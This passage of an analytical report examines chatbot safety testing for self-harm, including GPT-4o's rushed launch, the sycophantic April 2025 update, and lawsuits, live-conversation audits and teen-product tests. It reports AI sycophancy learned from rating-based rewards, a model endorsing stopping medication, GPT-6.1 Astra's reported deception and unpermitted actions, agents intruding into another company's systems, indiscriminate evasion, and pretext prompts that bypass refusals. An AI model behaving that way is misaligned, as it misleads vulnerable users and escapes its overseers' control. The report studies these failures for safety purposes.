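| Candidate | 385 (5.5%) | 240 (8%) | 625 |
| Current model for suicidal thoughts, candidate for the rest | 280 | 240 | 520 |

Blocking the candidate would leave 255 more failures than releasing it, but blocking could still be the better decision, because one answer that encourages suicide may be worse than several that miss a delusion. Using both models would avoid this tradeoff if a router always sent each conversation to the model that handles it better, and even an imperfect router might give better results than either model alone. The case for blocking is therefore strongest when the candidate gives more dangerous answers and the company has no tested way to keep it out of the conversations where it gives them.

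A third position is to leave adults free and protect minors separately. Adults have good reasons to discuss suicide frankly, such as writing a novel, grieving or trying to understand their own past, and rules written for a 13-year-old would treat them as children. Minors also benefit from chatbots. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues for giving them access with separate protections, and compares keeping AI from them until adulthood to making an earlier generation wait until 18 to use the internet.

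OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky explain that it turns on automatically for known or suspected teenagers and limits how far the chatbot can pretend to be human. They support separate versions for minors but ask for evidence that the safeguards work. Google also has separate rules for minors. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes restrictions on content that promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise, and classifiers that can block a request or trigger a safer reply.

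Separate teen and adult versions depend on guessing ages correctly, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that age prediction still has limits. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are teenagers, and the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for teenagers. It would give 100 teenagers the adult version and 450 adults the teen version. A company could identify more teenagers by accepting more mistakes about adults, but it can't rely on the teen version to make an unsafe adult version acceptable.

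A company could allow adults much more information and frankness than teenagers while applying the same launch gate to both versions for encouragement, manipulation and practical help with self-harm. Respect for adults' choices is a reason to answer an adult who has chosen to ask a frank question about suicide, but it does not justify telling an adult who describes a terrible week that giving up would be understandable. That person did not choose to be encouraged towards suicide, and the encouragement does not make them any freer.

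## What happened at later launches

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it had no public requirement that a model pass a self-harm test before launch, and people still disagree about whether it tested the model for long enough. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its staff had warned that the new version felt wrong.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

By 2024 OpenAI had known for several years that its models could give dangerous advice about self-harm. It knew much less about the effects of long, friendly conversations on people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

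The Raines allege in their complaint that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May, the day before Google presented its own new AI products, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to about a week to meet that date. They have yet to prove this in court.

In July 2024 The Washington Post quoted an unnamed source who said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the team that tests for catastrophic risks told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

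OpenAI therefore disputes that a week was too short, but not that some of the testing took only a week. The party is weaker evidence, because large companies book events in advance, and this does no harm if the launch date can still move. None of these accounts shows whether a bad test result could have delayed the launch.

In May 2024, the month of the launch, OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than today's. Georgetown Law quotes one of the team's departing leaders, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team did not focus on self-harm, so its closure is better evidence about the company's priorities than about any particular missing test.

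More testing time would probably not have exposed the harms that the families describe. The Post's report concerned tests for catastrophic harm, and spending three months instead of one week testing for biological weapons risks would not show how the model affects a lonely teenager. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's launch process a year later. The safety tests that could block a release were still mostly about people who set out to misuse the model. OpenAI tested answers to questions about suicide, but it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the process. The tests it allegedly skipped in 2024 are unlikely to have included ones that it still lacked in 2025.

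OpenAI also made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, mainly to its personality and helpfulness. A test in May 2024 could not have covered replies that resulted from later training. To catch those, OpenAI would have had to run a test of long conversations before every update.

Extra time could still have helped less directly. When outside testers tried GPT-4o's new voice feature, they thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. With a few months for testing instead of a week, someone might have studied how these attachments would affect a person with few friends. That autumn, OpenAI worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Using voice made no difference to people's mental and social outcomes, but those who used ChatGPT most had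 the worst outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

Even if the launch was rushed, as the Raines say, that may not explain their son's death. A jury might still consider it careless to release such a widely used product without finding out how people would come to rely on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails had alerted the company to a new kind of behaviour. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy among the things ChatGPT should avoid, but its launch process did not include a test for it, although its competitor Anthropic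 had developed one in 2022.

Engineers were then preparing the next update and had built many candidate versions. They kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave these to small groups of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

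Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. A member said the team thought HH felt off because it was too prone to prolonging conversations and flattered users excessively. OpenAI had four kinds of evidence to consider.

| Check | Result for HH | Why it did or did not reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests of skill and behaviour | Generally good | None measured sycophancy |
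| Safety tests | Among the best candidates | Mostly concerned malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred it | People often like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought it felt slightly off | They noticed how it behaved in conversation |

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but OpenAI has said only that "we" made the decision to release it. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had approved the release. OpenAI has since said that it was wrong to put trial users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts.

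OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it called them geniuses and praised absurd business ideas. It also endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so the faulty version reached a very large number of people in only a few days.

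#### What went wrong in training

OpenAI combines several reward signals to score replies in training, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

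An invented example shows how two harmless-looking changes can do this. The main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while users' ratings give the candid reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If ratings make up 10% of the combined score, the candid reply wins by 7.6 to 6.3. Two changes then each add 10 percentage points to the weight of ratings. With either change alone, ratings count for 20% and the candid reply still wins, by 7.2 to 6.6, so engineers who tested each change separately would have approved both. With both changes, ratings count for 30% and the flattering reply wins by 6.9 to 6.8.

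The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in part to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on such a test. To check such a model, a developer needs a measure that flattery does not improve, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong.

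Lack of time is a less convincing explanation here, because the Model Behavior team noticed the fault before release and managers only needed to delay the launch. Georgetown Law does note that the Financial Times had reported substantial cuts to OpenAI's safety testing two weeks earlier.

People still disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on the company's chat system to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. In that case, the review was badly organised, because it left out what the testers were telling one another.

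#### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have restored an even earlier version, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

GG matters more than HH in judging the harm. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew, so HH cannot have contributed to his death. He was presumably using GG in his last two weeks. The New York Times (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish a rate or prove that the chatbot caused the crises. But the newspaper described ChatGPT as acting like an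 echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

A company that withdraws a faulty update should test the version it restores, because the old version may seem safe only in comparison with the new one. OpenAI had no finished sycophancy test for comparing GG with earlier versions, so it was choosing partly by impression.

#### The promise to block future launches

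On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests and give its testers' impressions more weight.

Under that promise, Model Behavior's objection to HH could have been enough to stop it. But OpenAI did not set a threshold for stopping a release or name anyone with the power to stop one, so managers can still decide that an objection is too weak. OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of each update but did not promise to report blocked updates, so outsiders may never learn of those. In July, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them.

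### GPT-5 and the retirement of GPT-4o

By June 2025 OpenAI had a team working on how ChatGPT treated vulnerable users, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, presented the work to the company. In August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It flattered users less and argued more with delusional ideas.

Outside evidence supports the claim that GPT-5 was safer. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, said GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. However, it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT group also found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises, although it still responded poorly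 when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

Some users found the new model colder and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let people choose a friendlier personality. That month Turley also sent all employees an urgent message headed "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he said OpenAI was facing the strongest competitive pressure it ever had and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

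The message is good evidence that managers saw a commercial cost in the safer behaviour, but it does not show that anyone weakened a safety test. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. GPT-5.1 Instant later did slightly worse on mental health than the October version of GPT-5. A critic would expect this after such a message, but a small decline could also have other causes. OpenAI had given its staff a numerical growth target with a deadline but had published no equivalent limit on failures with users in crisis, so outsiders cannot tell what would have happened if the two had conflicted.

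OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT for about six months after GPT-5 became the default. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). The article reports that Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who used GPT-4o, died on about 12 February. Her parents allege that the chatbot planned her withdrawal from her medication and dismissed serious symptoms. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking, and said that ChatGPT should not replace medical care and that its newer models were better at recognising emergencies. The medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

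A safer new model does little for someone who is still using the old one. Suppose at-risk users have a million conversations, and the new model fails in 1% of its conversations and the old model in 5%. If 5% of the conversations are with the old model, it causes 2,500 of the 12,000 failures, or about a fifth. If users' attachment to the old model keeps that share at 15%, it causes 7,500 of 16,000, or almost half. A developer that releases a safer replacement therefore also has to decide how long to keep the old model running, weighing the risk of keeping it against the distress that removing it would cause users.

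### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters. In October 2025 it announced that it would fully ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with them by 25 November. A year earlier, two legal groups had filed what they called the first US wrongful-death suit of this kind against an AI company. They later represented five more families against Character.AI, according to their filing in *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, 2026).

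The company therefore knew of alleged harm to children for at least a year before it imposed the ban. Its managers made the decision themselves, and they restricted who could use the product without claiming to have made the model safe for children. Such a ban protects children even from faults that testers have not found, because children who are kept out never receive the model's replies. However, it also takes the product away from teenagers who used it safely, and it does not protect children whom the app mistakes for adults.

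A developer could impose the same restriction before launch if its tests with simulated teenagers went badly. It would lose some customers, but it would not have to separate children from a companion they were already attached to.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of internal test results. The tests reportedly found deception and actions the model did not have permission to take.

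Managers had recent reasons to take these results seriously. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A few days before the report about GPT-6.1, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models. Its spokesperson said the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

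The case shows that a large company can give up a planned release when its tests go badly, but not whether OpenAI would do so over a model's answers to people in crisis. If a program enters a computer system without permission, engineers can check the record it leaves, and the victim is another company that can complain the same day. But clinicians may disagree about a polite conversation in which a chatbot agrees with someone's despair. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so the delay probably hurt it less than delaying GPT-4o would have in May 2024.

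These differences help explain the decision, but they are poor reasons for treating self-harm less strictly, because a launch gate could cover only clear failures that clinicians agree on.

### The lawsuits

Families and governments are now asking courts to judge these release decisions. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that twelve California cases be handled together, and put them on hold until the court system assigned a trial judge. OpenAI had supported grouping the cases, while the Raines had opposed it, as had a bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had tested ChatGPT properly.

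Eight of the cases formed the original group, and their lawyers argue that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". Five concern people who died, aged between 16 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of these, the families also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That law will be difficult to apply to a company whose software wrote the words. What OpenAI's managers learned from tests before releasing the model could affect whether a court considers any help deliberate.

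In October 2026, lawyers from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other firms filed four more suits in San Francisco, which they expected to join the earlier cases (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One of the new suits follows the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

#### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts can hold the maker of a defective product liable without proof that it was careless, but this rule generally does not apply to services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service". If the courts agree, the families will have to depend more on showing that OpenAI was careless. It would then be central which tests OpenAI chose before launch, how much time it allowed for them and how it responded to warnings.

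The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against Character.AI in a Florida federal court. According to the National Law Review article, the court decided that the chatbot was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open after the judge let the claims proceed in May 2025. The accounts probably differ because the ruling came early in the case. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case at that stage decides only that the claims could succeed if the plaintiff proves the facts. The parties settled before the court reached a final decision that other judges could follow.

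#### Rulings so far

Federal judges in San Francisco have made two procedural rulings. One came in a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, over delusions that ChatGPT allegedly reinforced before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. OpenAI sought dismissal because the family had also sued in state court over Adams's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged self-harm is a different question from whether it encouraged harm to someone else. Testers have a similar reason to measure the two risks separately.

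The other ruling could make more evidence public. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025 for violent content but had not told the police, because it judged that the conversations showed no imminent and credible risk. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret, but allowed the parties to remove instructions for making weapons and one name, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She noted that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who had said she was a minor with mental health problems. If the published conversations include those replies, outsiders can compare them with the standards OpenAI applies in its tests.

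OpenAI has argued in the same litigation that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise the claims (Mathur-Ashton, November 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

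#### Florida and the eight other states

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. He alleges that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues and bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, WLRN reported. OpenAI pointed to its pause in training and said governments have an important role in setting safety standards. The judge had not yet ruled when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

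The order would take the final decision on new models away from OpenAI's managers, whose judgement failed in April 2025. But a ban on new models can also keep a worse one in use. If a court had stopped OpenAI's development work in May 2025, ChatGPT's users might have waited longer to move from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Uthmeier's request that ChatGPT stop prolonging conversations targets emotional reliance more directly and would not hold back a safer model.

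Eight more states sued on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately in their own courts, but the suits share lawyers and much of their text. The states accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, and of rushing out successive models with too little safety testing, according to Bernard and Hendrix. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reported.

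The states rely mainly on laws against misleading consumers, so they may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is likely to be the hardest part of the families' cases. Much could then depend on whether OpenAI's public statements matched its test results. If the company advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed frequent failures, those results would help the states. If it had clearly published the failures at the time, it could argue that it had disclosed the risk.

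The eight US states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that these share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The demand about self-improving models addresses a different danger from most of the allegations about children. To protect teenagers in crisis, a court could instead order OpenAI to set a maximum rate of dangerous answers and have an independent party check each model against it before release.

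## Checking after release whether the tests were right

Pre-release test results are predictions about how a model will treat its users. After release, the developer can check these predictions against live conversations, although privacy and the rarity of crises make this difficult.

### Comparing live conversations with the tests

The developer takes a random sample of live conversations, and a classifier picks out those that may involve a crisis. Clinicians read these and score the model's replies by the same criteria they used before release, so that nobody mistakes stricter scoring for a worse model.

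Clinicians also have to read some of the conversations that the classifier did not flag, just as they do when checking an automated grader. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a week and the classifier flags 5,000. Reviewers read 500 of these and find 10 dangerous replies, which suggests about 100 among all 5,000. They then read 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged conversations and find one more, which represents about 500 and raises the total estimate to about 600. Even if they had found none, there could still be almost 1,500 dangerous replies among the unflagged conversations. Reviewers can get a steadier estimate by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and giving each of these less weight.

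The developer then compares the failures with the test set.

| Live failures | Likely explanation | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble tests that the model passed | The tests were too easy, or the product behaves differently from the model tested | Replay the conversation in the test set-up and see whether the model fails there too |
| Resemble no test | The test set left out this situation | Write new tests for it |
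| Resemble tests that the model failed, at about the expected rate | The prediction was right | Reconsider whether that rate was acceptable |

People in crisis may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and they may not want a company's staff to read them. A developer can ask for permission, but the people who give it may differ from those who refuse. It can also let only programs read the conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and MIT did this. They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations and kept only the resulting labels. This protected users' privacy, but nobody could check the labels against what people had written.

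The Observer's *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that even the members of OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being did not know how the company had estimated the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania. One member said more information would be welcome.

### A review of 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used published tests and a review of live use to study Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received research funding from it. For privacy reasons, the company has not released the users' conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the review.

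The chatbot Ash has two layers of protection. Its model is supposed to recognise a risk and give the user a crisis line. A separate classifier checks the user's messages and can display a banner with sources of help. For the published tests, the researchers tested the model without the classifier and compared it with six general-purpose models, also without extra safeguards.

| Published test set | What it measures | Ash | The other six models |
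|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 30 questions about suicide | Direct answers | 11% | 19% to 68% |
| 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Harmful replies | 6% | 17% to 52% |
| SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests | Appropriate replies | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Attempts over several turns to get round a refusal | Safe replies | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Ash's low rate of direct answers is partly a weakness. It directly answered only about 5% of the least risky questions, such as requests for national statistics. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly in 25 of 100 runs, while the other models did so in 74 to 100. The researchers acknowledged that Ash might be avoiding the subject indiscriminately. Ash was also easier to mislead than one would expect from its 6% figure. When the researchers added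 a harmless-sounding pretext to the self-harm prompts, its rate of harmful replies to them rose from 0.4% to 10%.

For the live review, the researchers randomly selected 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An automated grader checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Clinicians then read the conversations that the grader had flagged but Ash's own classifier had not.

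| Stage of the review | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Grader flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Ash's classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Clinicians read | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user had written an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge to self-harm without mentioning any service, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. A clinician might think the third reply reasonably good, but the researchers counted it as a failure under a rule they had rightly set in advance.

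#### What the low failure rate means

The researchers reported a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the grader flagged. But 264 of those conversations involved no risk, so Ash could not have failed in them. Among the 80 confirmed cases the classifier had missed, the failure rate was 3.75%. That figure overstates the product's overall failure rate because it leaves out the cases the classifier caught. If all 456 of those were real, the rate would be 3 in 536, or about 0.56%.

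These figures omit cases that both the grader and the classifier missed. To look for those, clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without knowing what either program had decided. They found a risk in 6, and Ash had given crisis resources in all 6. The researchers concluded that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations, but most conversations involve no risk. With only 6 conversations that did, the true success rate for users at risk could be as low as 54%.

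Ruling out a 1% failure rate would require about 300 failure-free conversations, all with users at risk. About one in 100 of Ash's conversations involves a user at risk, so clinicians would have to read 30,000 random ones to find 300. On a general chatbot where one in 1,000 conversations involves a user at risk, they would have to read 300,000, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

Ash's low failure rate therefore gives some evidence of safety, especially for openly expressed risks, but it does not rule out that many cases were missed. A developer can estimate how many cases its monitoring misses from a source that does not depend on its classifiers, such as complaints from users and families. If 50 complaints concern dangerous replies and the classifier flagged only 20 of those conversations, it is probably also missing a large share of the dangerous replies that nobody complained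 about. The strange emails that Altman received in March 2025 were a warning from this kind of source.

The review counted only missing crisis resources, so a conversation in which Ash gave a hotline number and then agreed that the user was a burden would have counted as a success. The study also cannot show whether the published tests predicted live behaviour, because the tests mostly measured harmful answers from the bare model, while the live review measured referrals by the complete product. To find out, the researchers would have to score the same kind of failure in both.

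### Emotional use and the delayed break reminders

Some harm may not be visible in any single reply. Someone might have hundreds of pleasant, harmless conversations and gradually stop seeing friends. OpenAI and MIT looked for such effects in a survey and a month-long trial in late 2024.

The survey had 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from unusually heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. These users were slightly more likely than the others to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the website, and Phang and colleagues warned that letting people choose whether to answer could have skewed the results. People ashamed of depending on a chatbot might well have closed the pop-up.

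*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 adults agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Heavy users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start.

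The trial can't show that the extra time caused these problems, because the researchers did not assign anyone to spend more time with ChatGPT. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and also used ChatGPT more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how people's loneliness would have changed without one. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial is a poor guide to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

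The researchers did assign voice and text at random. People using voice did slightly better than those using text for the same length of time, though the advantage shrank with heavier use. However, voice users also talked for longer, and comparing people at equal lengths of use hides any harm that voice does by keeping them talking. Without the trial, someone might have concluded from live data that voice makes people dependent, because in ordinary use voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations.

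The study gave OpenAI's safety researchers the idea of encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for this. Three employees said some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI dropped the idea and returned to it only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

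The critics reasonably questioned whether heavy use caused harm, but a reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so it needs much less evidence than a decision to cancel a model. OpenAI could also have addressed their question by showing the reminders to a random half of the people with very long sessions. If that half had then used ChatGPT less and felt less lonely than the other half, this would have been good evidence that heavy use was doing harm.

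### Testing ChatGPT for Teens as users receive it

Outsiders can open accounts and test a released product, though they can't sample the company's live conversations. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The OpenAI Foundation partly funds the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, which did the work, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

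The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it. They used free and paid accounts registered to teenagers aged 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account, and a few registered to 19-year-olds. They found failures in five main areas:

- Parental alerts often did not arrive.
- ChatGPT often failed to refer teenagers in crisis to a service or professional.
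- It still talked like a friend. When told that friends thought the user talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."
- Teenagers could easily skip the tutoring mode and get finished homework.
- Accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even when the user claimed to be 13.

Three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a referral. The testers ran those 201 on a 13-year-old's account before and after the launch to test responses to a crisis.

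| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, professional or other medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

With 201 prompts, the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance, but the 10-point fall in hotlines is less likely to be. Nearly every reply before the launch included a question, usually to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. Common Sense Media acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The decline therefore affects teenagers but may not have been caused by the teen settings.

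ChatGPT generally did not give children dangerous instructions, although the rating sounds as though it did. It withheld self-harm methods, refused to help conceal an eating disorder and often gave advice that the clinicians considered sound. The group gave its worst rating because ChatGPT fell below a 95% standard for referrals on three severe risks: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis or mania. That standard did not count advice to tell a trusted adult as a referral. A reply that urged a 13-year-old to wake her mother immediately could therefore fail, even though it might help her more than a phone number. The missing safety questions seem a more serious fault, because without them ChatGPT cannot find out how much danger the user is in.

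#### Parental alerts and age prediction

The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and held openly alarming conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. In several weeks of other tests, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of the first serious disclosure.

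OpenAI objected that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links the accounts. It argued in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing might have ended before the parental controls were fully active. It also told Engadget that a technical issue might have delayed the alerts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the institute replied that it had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. When Common Sense Media checked its accounts, some had been linked for more than three hours and others for less.

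The group concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations. Its results fit that explanation, but the three-hour delay or a technical fault could also explain them. A better test would use accounts linked several days earlier, some with months of ordinary homework questions and others with earlier signs of distress. OpenAI's objection is reasonable for the newest accounts, but it does not explain the weak crisis replies, which do not depend on linking. Even a three-hour gap could matter to a worried parent who links the accounts on the night of a crisis. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after reviewing the draft report.

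The evidence on age prediction is weaker. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and talked about middle school, puberty and being 13. ChatGPT's replies referred to the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI says its prediction also uses the age of the account and patterns of use, so new accounts may be especially hard to classify. The test shows that the system can miss an obvious case, but not how often it misses teenagers or mistakes adults for teenagers.

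#### Faults that only the finished product reveals

A developer who tests the model through the API can't find out whether a parent's phone receives an alert or how the product's other features behave in a crisis. During a conversation about hearing voices and four days without sleep, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two versions of a reply. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. Both requests are inappropriate, and the first could also do harm later. If OpenAI used such choices in training, as it has used thumbs-up ratings, the preferences of someone in a psychotic episode could help shape the next model.

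The break reminders that OpenAI eventually introduced are a useful idea, but in the product test they appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. They did not appear in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats. A lonely teenager who opens a new chat for each subject could therefore talk all evening without seeing one.

### Human review and escalation

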